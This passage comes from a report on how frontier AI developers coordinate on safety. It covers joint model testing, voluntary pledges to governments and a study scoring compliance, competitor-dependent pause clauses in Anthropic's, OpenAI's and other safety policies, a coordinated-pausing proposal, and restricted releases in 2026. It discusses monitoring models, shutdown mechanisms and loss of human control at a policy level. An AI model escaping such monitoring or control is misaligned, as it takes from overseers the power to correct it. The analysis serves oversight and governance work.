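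The clearest effects were on the tests. Bowman and colleagues say that examining OpenAI's models helped Anthropic improve its tools, and OpenAI concluded that more standardised testing software would make another round easier. Anthropic expected joint exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise with unfamiliar models. It thought that publishing its tests would reach more developers. Anthropic later released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to audit other models. Rivals can run it without negotiating a joint exercise.

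The companies' commercial relationship remained difficult even as they cooperated on safety testing. According to Dataconomy, Anthropic cut off a separate OpenAI team's access to Claude after the research, accusing OpenAI of breaking its terms of service by using Claude to improve competing products. Leaders at both companies still said they wanted more joint testing, as AiNews' *OpenAI and Anthropic share models for joint AI safety testing* reported that August.

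### A second agreement in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more formal arrangement the following year. On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that talks had begun before that summer's security incidents at OpenAI. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the proposal as legally binding. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models, look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, and promise not to keep the other's data.

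Accounts differ on what happened to the deal. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* says it was unclear whether the companies had finalised it before the incidents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) claims they abandoned it after it reached the contract stage. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary from late October, describes the negotiations as ongoing. The Information's report relied on a person with direct knowledge of the talks, and its headline supports only the claim that the companies came close to a deal.

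A contract could have made testing more regular than a one-off pilot, but the proposal excluded unreleased models, which was also the pilot's main limitation. The promise not to keep data could also make findings harder to check. Both 2025 reports included excerpts from the conversations, so readers could judge some of the evidence. If testers had to delete such records and a company disputed a finding, outsiders might have only two conflicting accounts.

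Cooperation may also be spreading beyond this pair. OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). This work may not include testing one another's models.

### Musk's proposal for testing before release

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, Elon Musk suggested in July 2026 that leading developers hold a safety call every few weeks and review one another's models before launch, while a release can still be stopped. Government would step in only as a last resort. Musk expanded on the idea at a conference on 14 September. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* lists his proposed participants as his own company, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google,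 Meta and three or four leading Chinese developers. He compared the present system to marking your own homework, and though he admitted that his alternative wasn't perfect, he thought it would be far more likely to find problems. He said his rivals hadn't agreed to it.

ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026) quotes Elon Musk as wanting every company's safety tests to run on every other company's models. With eight or nine companies, each new model would undergo seven or eight sets of tests, and one full round would take 56 or 72 evaluations, compared with two in the pilot. Digi24's *Companiile americane și chineze de IA, față în față* reports that Musk said companies could start quickly and that China would probably agree. But the work that Anthropic described for a single partner makes a quick start at full scale doubtful.

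Trade secrets are a more basic obstacle. Anyone who tests an unreleased model learns how capable it is and perhaps when it will launch, which can make a race more dangerous. A tester could also use the model's answers to train its own model, a practice called distillation. Felstead lists sharing competitively sensitive information among the antitrust concerns that joint safety work raises. A ban on keeping data, like the one in the proposed OpenAI–Anthropic deal, would help only against distillation. The developer could instead run its rivals' tests itself and send back only the results, but it would then see the questions in advance and could train the model to pass them.

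Rivals also have a conflict of interest. A company about to launch a competing product could gain by exaggerating a risk to delay the other model. Two companies that test each other regularly might both be lenient, since each knows that its own model is next. Musk in effect answers the worry about exaggeration by saying that rivalry is useful, because competitors have every reason to look hard for risks and raise the alarm. With seven or eight testers, others could check a doubtful warning, and a private deal to be lenient would be harder to sustain. Testers could warn but not veto, so a single hostile rival couldn't block a launch, but a developer could also release a model despite a justified warning.

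The pilot can't show how serious these conflicts would be, because neither company had a launch at stake when it reported on the other. Independent evaluators, whom Amodei wants to give employee-level access, would have less to gain from delaying a developer's launch. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* contrasts independent evaluation with testing by competitors. The two could be combined if competitors wrote the tests and an outside evaluator ran them, reporting any failures but not the model's other answers. The developer wouldn't see the questions in advance, and its rivals would learn much less about the model.

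## Public pledges to governments and how well companies kept them

Most of Musk's rivals have made safety promises to governments, though they haven't agreed to test one another's models. Companies have signed four main pledges since 2023. All are voluntary, and none includes a penalty for breaking it.

| Pledge | Promise on sharing information | Promise on releasing models | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
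| White House commitments, July 2023 | Work toward sharing information on risks with companies and governments | Test models before major public releases | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish how they manage severe risks | Withhold a model if they can't keep its risks below their own limits | A published safety framework by February 2025 |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Meet to set standards and best practices | Monitor models during training and deployment | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
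| Paris Call, November 2026 | Strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents | Allow outside evaluation and build shutdown mechanisms | None |

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies made the first pledge to the Biden White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe eight commitments. The companies promised to:

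- attack their own models to find weaknesses, and have outside experts do the same
- share information about risks
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run it
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them
- publish what their models can do, where they fall short and how they did in safety tests
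- research risks to society
- help with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

The second commitment was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. A company that tried to share information but failed would arguably have kept that promise. The signatories also agreed to join a forum to develop common standards, and to test models before major releases for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and the ability to copy themselves. They aimed to make products safe before releasing them to the public, but named no test result that would stop a launch.

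The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and everything else then on the market. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore release its best model yet without the commitments applying to it. When the second group joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which closed that gap. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. Biden's executive order on AI has since been revoked, but nobody has formally withdrawn the commitments.

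Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, including several from outside the United States, such as Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, the United Arab Emirates' G42 and China's Zhipu. Their promise on release went further than any other pledge's. Each company would define thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme, would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. But each company sets its own thresholds, so two companies with equally dangerous models could make opposite decisions without either breaking its pledge.

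### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. Two of the Frontier Model Forum's six members are therefore outside the Accord.

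Each signatory promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, give an internal team the power to check that monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text.

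None of the four layers involves warning a rival. A company could discover a jailbreak that works on everybody's models, fix its own, tell only its board, and still comply. The companies also set no condition under which they would have to withhold a model.

The dates came later. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies, and the White House issued a statement afterwards. As CNA quotes it, the companies agreed to do the following by 31 December 2026:

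- form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety
- announce a process for introducing internal controls, including controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

The White House said the six companies "committed" to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, but only that they "will aim" to have the independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The phrase "minimum internal standards" could mean one shared standard or a separate one written by each company.

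The Accord provides no legal remedy if a company misses a date. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law eventually. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as "self-policing". A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October, or by about 1 February. It could check whether the companies met both deadlines, although its task is much broader.

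### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which relays a list from the Canadian prime minister's office, adds four civil society groups: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan as an early supporter, though Japan isn't on the Canadian list. The US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but neither the United States nor China signed.

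The Paris signatories made the most direct promise about warnings, agreeing to strengthen early alerts and reports of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and loss of human control over an AI system. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), they will also study whether to create an international mechanism for this, so they have not yet settled who would receive the warnings. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks.

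Developers also promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and set up ways to interrupt them. BetaKit describes the last promise as a commitment to shut systems down when things go wrong, but ABC Color's account of the French communiqué mentions only setting up the mechanisms. A company can do that without promising when it will use them, and *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories set no shared risk limits.

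The communiqué gives no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews (2026) points out. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents, but that the Call had no means of enforcement and nobody to follow up on it. He said that this approach had failed before.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed all four pledges. Google and Meta signed all but the Paris Call, and Microsoft signed all but the Accord. Amazon signed neither of the 2026 pledges. An alert system limited to signatories of the Paris Call would therefore leave out Google and Meta, and common standards under the Accord wouldn't bind Microsoft or Amazon.

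### How a promise becomes a percentage

Wang and colleagues checked what the signatories of the 2023 pledge had done. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, two to seven per commitment, using wording from the White House document. They collected what each company had published about its own conduct up to 31 December 2024, leaving out leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed.

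A company earned a point for an item if its public documents showed that it had done what the item described. Two of the researchers separately made all 480 decisions, one for each of 16 companies on each of 30 items. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For example, the only criterion for one item was whether a company protects children.

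Information sharing, which has four items, is an example of how the scoring works. The table gives the points for Amazon and Adobe and the totals for all 16 companies.

| Item | Amazon | Adobe | Companies with the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares non-public information with other companies | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Belongs to a forum or similar mechanism | 1 | 1 | 16 |
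| The forum shares information on risks | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Score | 75% | 25% | 34 of 64 points, or 53% |

Every company earned the third point by belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST set up. Amazon earned the first and fourth points because it also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. Adobe helps develop a standard for labelling digital content, but Wang and colleagues found no sign that this work involved confidential information, so that work earned Adobe no points. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the government point, for agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

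Amazon's points show that a company can score well on little evidence. Amazon received two points for sharing information through the Forum, but the Forum's members didn't agree on what they could share or how until they signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, three months after the study's cut-off date. Amazon got the points for joining the Forum and would have got them even if it had never sent a warning.

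### What the companies scored

Across all the items, the companies earned 256 of the 480 possible points, an average of 53.3%. Information sharing alone coincidentally also averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points, or 83.3%. Among other things, it lost points for not documenting a programme to detect threats from its own staff and not reporting its model's limitations. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%.

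Those top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. Membership itself earned two of the 30 available points, or 6.7 percentage points, which explains about a fifth of the gap. The Forum may have helped its members to meet the commitments, or companies that already did more safety work may have been more likely to join. The first seven signatories also scored higher than the September group, averaging 69% against 44.6%, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the earlier group's existing practices fitted the commitments better.

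Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, but its results section gives 22.9%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data analytics company, which has a score of zero in the abstract but 100% in a chart of the results. The 16 companies average 16.7% if Palantir scores zero and 22.9% if it scores 100%, in which case only ten companies are at zero. The overall average of 53.3% uses the higher score, so it doesn't quite match the 17%.

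On either count, most companies had published too little about weight security to earn any points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points. The others may still have protected their weights and had good reason not to publish how, and some signatories barely develop models at all.

The researchers scored promises that didn't apply to a company in different ways. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated content, but companies with few models of their own could score zero for not explaining how they protected those models. Anthropic made no audio or image models, so it received four of its 24 points by default. It scored 77% on the remaining 26 items.

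The ranking also depends partly on how the items are weighted. Every item has equal weight, so public reporting, with seven items, counts three and a half times as much as rewards for reporting flaws, with two. Google scores higher than Microsoft this way, but if the eight commitments had equal weight instead, Microsoft would lead by about 74% to 72%.

### Why a high score is not coordination

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company could have kept the other seven without publishing evidence and received no points for them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but think it fair to judge public promises by public evidence, and they note that companies could often disclose more without disadvantage to themselves. That standard is reasonable for accountability, but it means that an average score of 53% doesn't show that companies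 kept 53% of their promises.

The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps and subtracted nothing for conduct that undermined them. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A hypothetical company that belongs only to the government consortium, but whose engineers privately call their counterparts at rival companies about every jailbreak they find, would score 25% on information sharing. A company that joins the Frontier Model Forum but never sends anyone a warning would score 75%. If the score were based on whether warnings reach the people who need them, the first company would rank higher.

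The scores also don't measure how much the pledge changed what companies did. All 16 companies earned the point for describing their models' capabilities, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. To measure the pledge's effect, a researcher would need to know what each company did before signing, or compare the signers with similar companies that never signed.

The larger problem for judging coordination is that most of the 30 items concern what a company does alone. Only four involve working with other companies: three of the items on information sharing and one on developing standards for labelling content. A company could earn the other 26 points without speaking to a competitor and score 87%, higher than OpenAI's actual result. No item covers whether a company delayed or withheld a model because of what its tests found. Perfect scores for all sixteen companies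 would show that each was publicly doing what it had promised, but would give almost no information about whether they made any release decision together.

### Later checks

Because the evidence ends in 2024, the scores predate the Forum's agreement, the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models, and both pledges of 2026. Only repeated scoring could show whether companies have improved. Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment that uses 100 items to score how much developers disclose about their data, computing power, models and effects on society. They also cite Ranking Digital Rights, which has scored technology and telecommunications companies since 2015. A review that drew on internal documents and interviews found that its 2018 index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information. An index can therefore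 put pressure on companies even though it covers only what they disclose.

The Seoul pledge is easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework. METR's 2025 list of companies with published safety policies includes ten of the sixteen signatories. The missing six are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. This count is rough, because METR may have left out some published frameworks. Publishing a framework also doesn't show that a company would follow it when a launch was at stake. That depends on the company's written rules for pausing.

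Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state a specific goal and the evidence that would show it was met, suit the companies that sign, and let the public verify the results. They praise a web page on which Anthropic lists its commitments next to what it has done about each, though they don't treat the page as proof that Anthropic has met those commitments.

The Paris Call does poorly on the first two recommendations. Its promises have no dates and cover companies as different as OpenAI and Synthesia, which makes AI video. Its promises on public verification are better. ABC Color reports that signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in standardised formats and collect them in a public repository. Readers could then compare models and see whose results were missing, provided the companies ran similar tests and didn't label unfavourable results sensitive.

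The Accord's milestones are more precise. By February 2027 an outsider could ask five yes-or-no questions about each company: whether it had formed the internal team, hired the auditor, announced its process, adopted minimum standards and convened the board committee. Only the announcement is inherently public. Hiring an auditor is also a much smaller achievement than passing an audit, and under the Accord the auditor reports to the company's own board committee. The six companies' only joint promise, to meet to set standards, has no date among the December milestones.

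## Written rules for pausing, and clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI made a more drastic promise in its 2018 Charter, five years before the first White House pledge. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development would become a race that left too little time for safety precautions.

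### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as one example of a trigger. If the other project were Anthropic's, OpenAI would have to judge that Anthropic is value-aligned and safety-conscious, has a more than 50% chance of building AGI within two years, and is likely to build it before OpenAI does.

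An outsider can't check any of these judgements. OpenAI named no test for being value-aligned and no projects that would qualify. Its forecast is private, and so is much of the evidence behind it, because both companies' best models may be unreleased. Two honest forecasters could give Anthropic a 45% and a 55% chance from the same evidence, and only the second would tell OpenAI to stop competing. If OpenAI put the chance at 40% and Anthropic built AGI eighteen months later, that wouldn't prove the forecast was unreasonable. OpenAI also didn't define assistance, which could mean anything from lending a few engineers to ending its own training runs.

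OpenAI nevertheless presented the clause as a real constraint. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to keep the company's incentives sound. OpenAI's April 2026 principles don't mention the clause. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That slightly overstates the evidence, since the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June. In the new principles, OpenAI expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to "sufficiently solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems before proceeding further". This sounds like a joint pause, though Desmarais reports no condition that would start one.

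### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 with a promise that depended much less on rivals. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

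There was an exception, though, and it grew over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

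Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet. It now separates what it will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it will keep its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models is only a recommendation for the industry.

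Williams and Freund report a second reason. Reaching a danger threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, so the company had an incentive not to conclude that it had reached one. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. The threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Two weeks later, Anthropic's new policy replaced this threshold with a much higher one. The timing fits both the company's explanation that the old rules distorted its judgement and a less flattering one, that Anthropic raised the threshold as its models approached it.

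Anthropic replaced the pause with three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic must believe | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
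| Competitors are careful | There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that strong argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

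Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the risks that other developers would create anyway, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. Anthropic has to explain that reasoning, including what it knows about competitors' safeguards, in a Risk Report, which it publishes with redactions every three to six months. It must also publish changes to the policy by the day they take effect. But the commitments that depend on competitors don't require Anthropic to announce when one of the three situations begins or ends, so a rival might not know whether Anthropic is currently obliged to delay.

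The first two situations also leave a large gap between them. Suppose Anthropic and four competitors are close to a highly capable model, and three of the four have excellent safeguards. Anthropic doesn't have a clear lead, and not all its competitors are careful, so neither promise to delay applies. If each of the four independently had an 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all four were would be only 41%, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence about each one. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* similarly criticizes Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down if every rival did, arguing that one of them never will.

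Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead has a different weakness, because it lapses as a competitor catches up. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's racing model, the leader takes more risk as its lead shrinks, and the wording of the promise would allow Anthropic to do the same.

### Whether the revision made things worse

Critics disagree about whether Anthropic's original promise was unconditional. A commenter in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that Anthropic had turned an unconditional policy into a conditional one, and could have stated the condition from the start if it had always meant one. Williams and Freund reply that the old exception made every commitment conditional in principle. They concede that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and didn't correct people who took it that way.

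Even if the old promise was conditional, the default has changed. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and needed a reason concerning its competitors to weaken them, but now it starts from weaker ones and needs a reason to strengthen them. This matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, which it expects to happen often. Poor information used to be a reason to keep the safeguards, but under the new wording it means the promises to delay don't apply.

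The strongest point in Anthropic's favour is that it might not have kept the old promise. Williams and Freund already doubted that it would ever pause. If it had invoked the exception instead, it would have had a motive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They think openly dropping the promise was better than pausing and falling behind or using the exception. Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He describes the company as giving up on hard barriers to release and relying on arguments that it finds reasonable. But he too preferred an open retreat to a silent change just before a launch.

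Williams and Freund still see a loss, because the sacrifice involved in a pause would have made Anthropic's warning believable and might have pushed governments to act. They think a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable but defends the release won't have the same effect. They also say that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it thinks companies can't solve the problem alone. In their view, it could also have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

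Anthropic can still pause when no rule requires it. It said so explicitly in an April 2026 update to the policy, and its delay that November shows that it sometimes will. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. As with OpenAI's Charter, the condition is a belief held inside the company, so outsiders would have to rely on the company to say when it was met.

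### How other developers' policies depend on rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for classifying dangerous capabilities, includes a competitor clause with tighter conditions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer produces a model with a High or Critical capability, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI makes these judgements itself, but it must publicly acknowledge the change.

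OpenAI could narrow, widen or remove the competitor clause when it rewrites its Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

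Google DeepMind was vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It didn't specify how many developers had to adopt them or how similar the safeguards had to be.

Meta's framework of the same month has no explicit exception of this kind, but a competitor's release could still change what the policy required of Meta. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a competitor had already released a model that could help with the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model enabled nothing new and fell below the threshold.

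### How two companies can lower each other's safeguards

Imagine two companies, A and B, whose safeguards we can score from 0 to 10. Both start at 10, and both have policies that let them lower their safeguards to the level they believe the other has. Much about safeguards is secret, so suppose each underestimates the other by one point. A thinks B is at 9, so it drops to 9. B then thinks A is at 8, so it drops to 8. By the same reasoning, A drops to 7 and B to 6. Each has followed its policy, and neither intended to start a race to the bottom.

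A rule like OpenAI's, that a company must remain stronger than its rival, can prevent this decline. If A has to stay one point above its estimate of B and thinks B is at 9, it stays at 10. But the margin has to be at least as large as the error. If each company underestimates the other by two points, A thinks B is at 8 and drops to 9, B thinks A is at 7 and drops to 8, and the decline begins again. Such errors are quite plausible. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, acknowledges that the company makes safety decisions without knowing its rivals' standards, and calls for shared thresholds so that caution doesn't put a developer at a disadvantage.

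Even with perfect information, if B really does fall to 5 because of a mistake, A may drop to 5 as well. When B discovers its mistake, it can point out that A is also at 5 and keep its own safeguards there. A clause that permits reductions therefore needs an expiry date, after which the old safeguards return unless the company shows that the reason for lowering them still exists.

A clause that makes both companies raise their safeguards is harder to write. If A's safeguards are at 5 and B's are at 7, a duty to match the better company makes A rise to 7, but if both are at 5, it changes nothing. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has a similar problem. It applies only once the competitors are already careful, so two companies with the same wording could each wait indefinitely for the other.

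They could avoid this by making the promise depend on the other company's signature instead of its finished safeguards. For example, each could sign the following:

> We will reach level 9 by 1 June if our competitor signs the same commitment by 1 March. An outside auditor will check both companies. We will not go below level 7 whatever our competitor does, and we will give 90 days' public notice before lowering any safeguard.

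Once both have signed, both must rise to 9. If only one signs, it doesn't have to rise, but the minimum of 7 still protects the public. Neither company can gain much from a surprise reduction, because the notice period gives the other three months to respond. The companies would still have to agree on what counts as a level 9 safeguard and find out whether competition law allowed the agreement. A third company that hadn't signed could also undercut them both.

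Amodei believes good practices can spread without a contract. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This is his own account of his company's influence, and it is more plausible for practices that job candidates can see and like than for expensive security measures that nobody outside the company notices. Anthropic's written promise to match a competitor's better safeguard could cover some of these measures, but only if the competitor reveals enough about them, and Anthropic decides whether the cost is comparable.

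### Pausing together after a failed test

None of these policies requires a company that discovers a danger to warn its rivals, or requires the rivals to stop. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a scheme that would do both. It works as follows:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development. A company whose model could carry out a serious cyberattack unaided might stop training and releasing it.
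3. The other developers receive notice of the discovery and pause related work of their own.
4. Developers analyse the capability and put adequate safeguards in place.
5. They resume the paused work only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme differs from an ordinary safety policy because rivals pause too. Suppose a company is three months ahead and needs a two-month pause. Its lead shrinks to one month if its rival keeps working at full speed, but stays at three if the rival pauses for the same two months. Even if the notice takes two weeks to reach the rival, the leader loses only half a month. A company that expects its rivals to pause therefore has less reason to avoid strict tests.

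The notice could also prompt a rival to speed up instead of pausing, because it reveals how capable the model is. Companies may then be ready to end the pause at different times. If the company that gave the warning needs four months to build its safeguards and a rival needs one, the rival must either wait three more months or overtake it.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily in response to public pressure. A company could start immediately, without anyone's agreement. But the public may never hear about a failed test, especially if the model is unreleased, and so can't object to it. A company that tests thoroughly and publishes its failures may also attract more criticism than one that barely tests.

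In another version, developers agree in advance on the conditions under which they will all pause. This gives each developer some assurance that the others will pause too, and a clear promise to hold them to. But if each company still tests its own models, it can choose easy tests or interpret a borderline result in its own favour. A developer outside the agreement could also keep working while the others pause. Competition authorities might object because rivals would be agreeing to delay products.

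Companies can avoid self-serving tests by having one shared auditor test all their models and agreeing to pause together if any model fails. But they then all depend on that auditor's accuracy. Suppose six companies each submit four models a year and the auditor wrongly fails 5% of safe models. If all 24 models are safe, the auditor will cause an average of 1.2 unnecessary pauses a year, each affecting all six companies. The companies would soon press for easier tests, which would miss more real dangers. The auditor would also need deep access to unreleased models and a source of income that the companies couldn't threaten to withdraw.

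The strictest version makes testing and pausing a legal duty. A government could punish a domestic developer that ignored a failed test, but developers in other countries could continue unless their governments passed similar laws. Legislators would also have to define the tests clearly enough for courts to enforce, while leaving room to change them as models improve. Anthropic's experience suggests this would be hard, since it found its threshold for automating AI research difficult to apply after less than a year.

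No frontier developer appears to have adopted any version of the full scheme. Felstead wrote in 2025 that the structure of a formal agreement needed further work. Developers test their own models, and some have written down when they would hold one back. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could use its channel to send rivals the notice, but they have no duty to send one or to pause when they receive one.

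## Restricted releases, delays and pauses in 2026

Developers had no scheme for pausing together in 2026, but they repeatedly held back models and training runs. The table lists the main cases up to December. The companies mostly acted for their own reasons, but in June the US government ordered one hold and requested another.

| Date | What the developer held back | Reason given | Outsiders known to be involved | How long it lasted and what ended it |
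|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI: stronger hacking abilities, reserved for vetted defenders under Trusted Access for Cyber | The abilities help attackers as well as defenders | Government officials, briefed on a later version | Still running in September |
| 7 April | Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview, limited to Project Glasswing | Hacking ability, with safeguards not yet ready | About 40 organisations with access, some in government | 63 days, until Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Claude Fable 5 |
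| 12 June | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, suspended for everyone | US export-control order | US government and Amazon | 19 days for Fable 5; Anthropic added a filter and the government lifted the order |
| 26 June | OpenAI: GPT-5.6, limited to selected partners | US government request | US government | OpenAI planned a general release within weeks |
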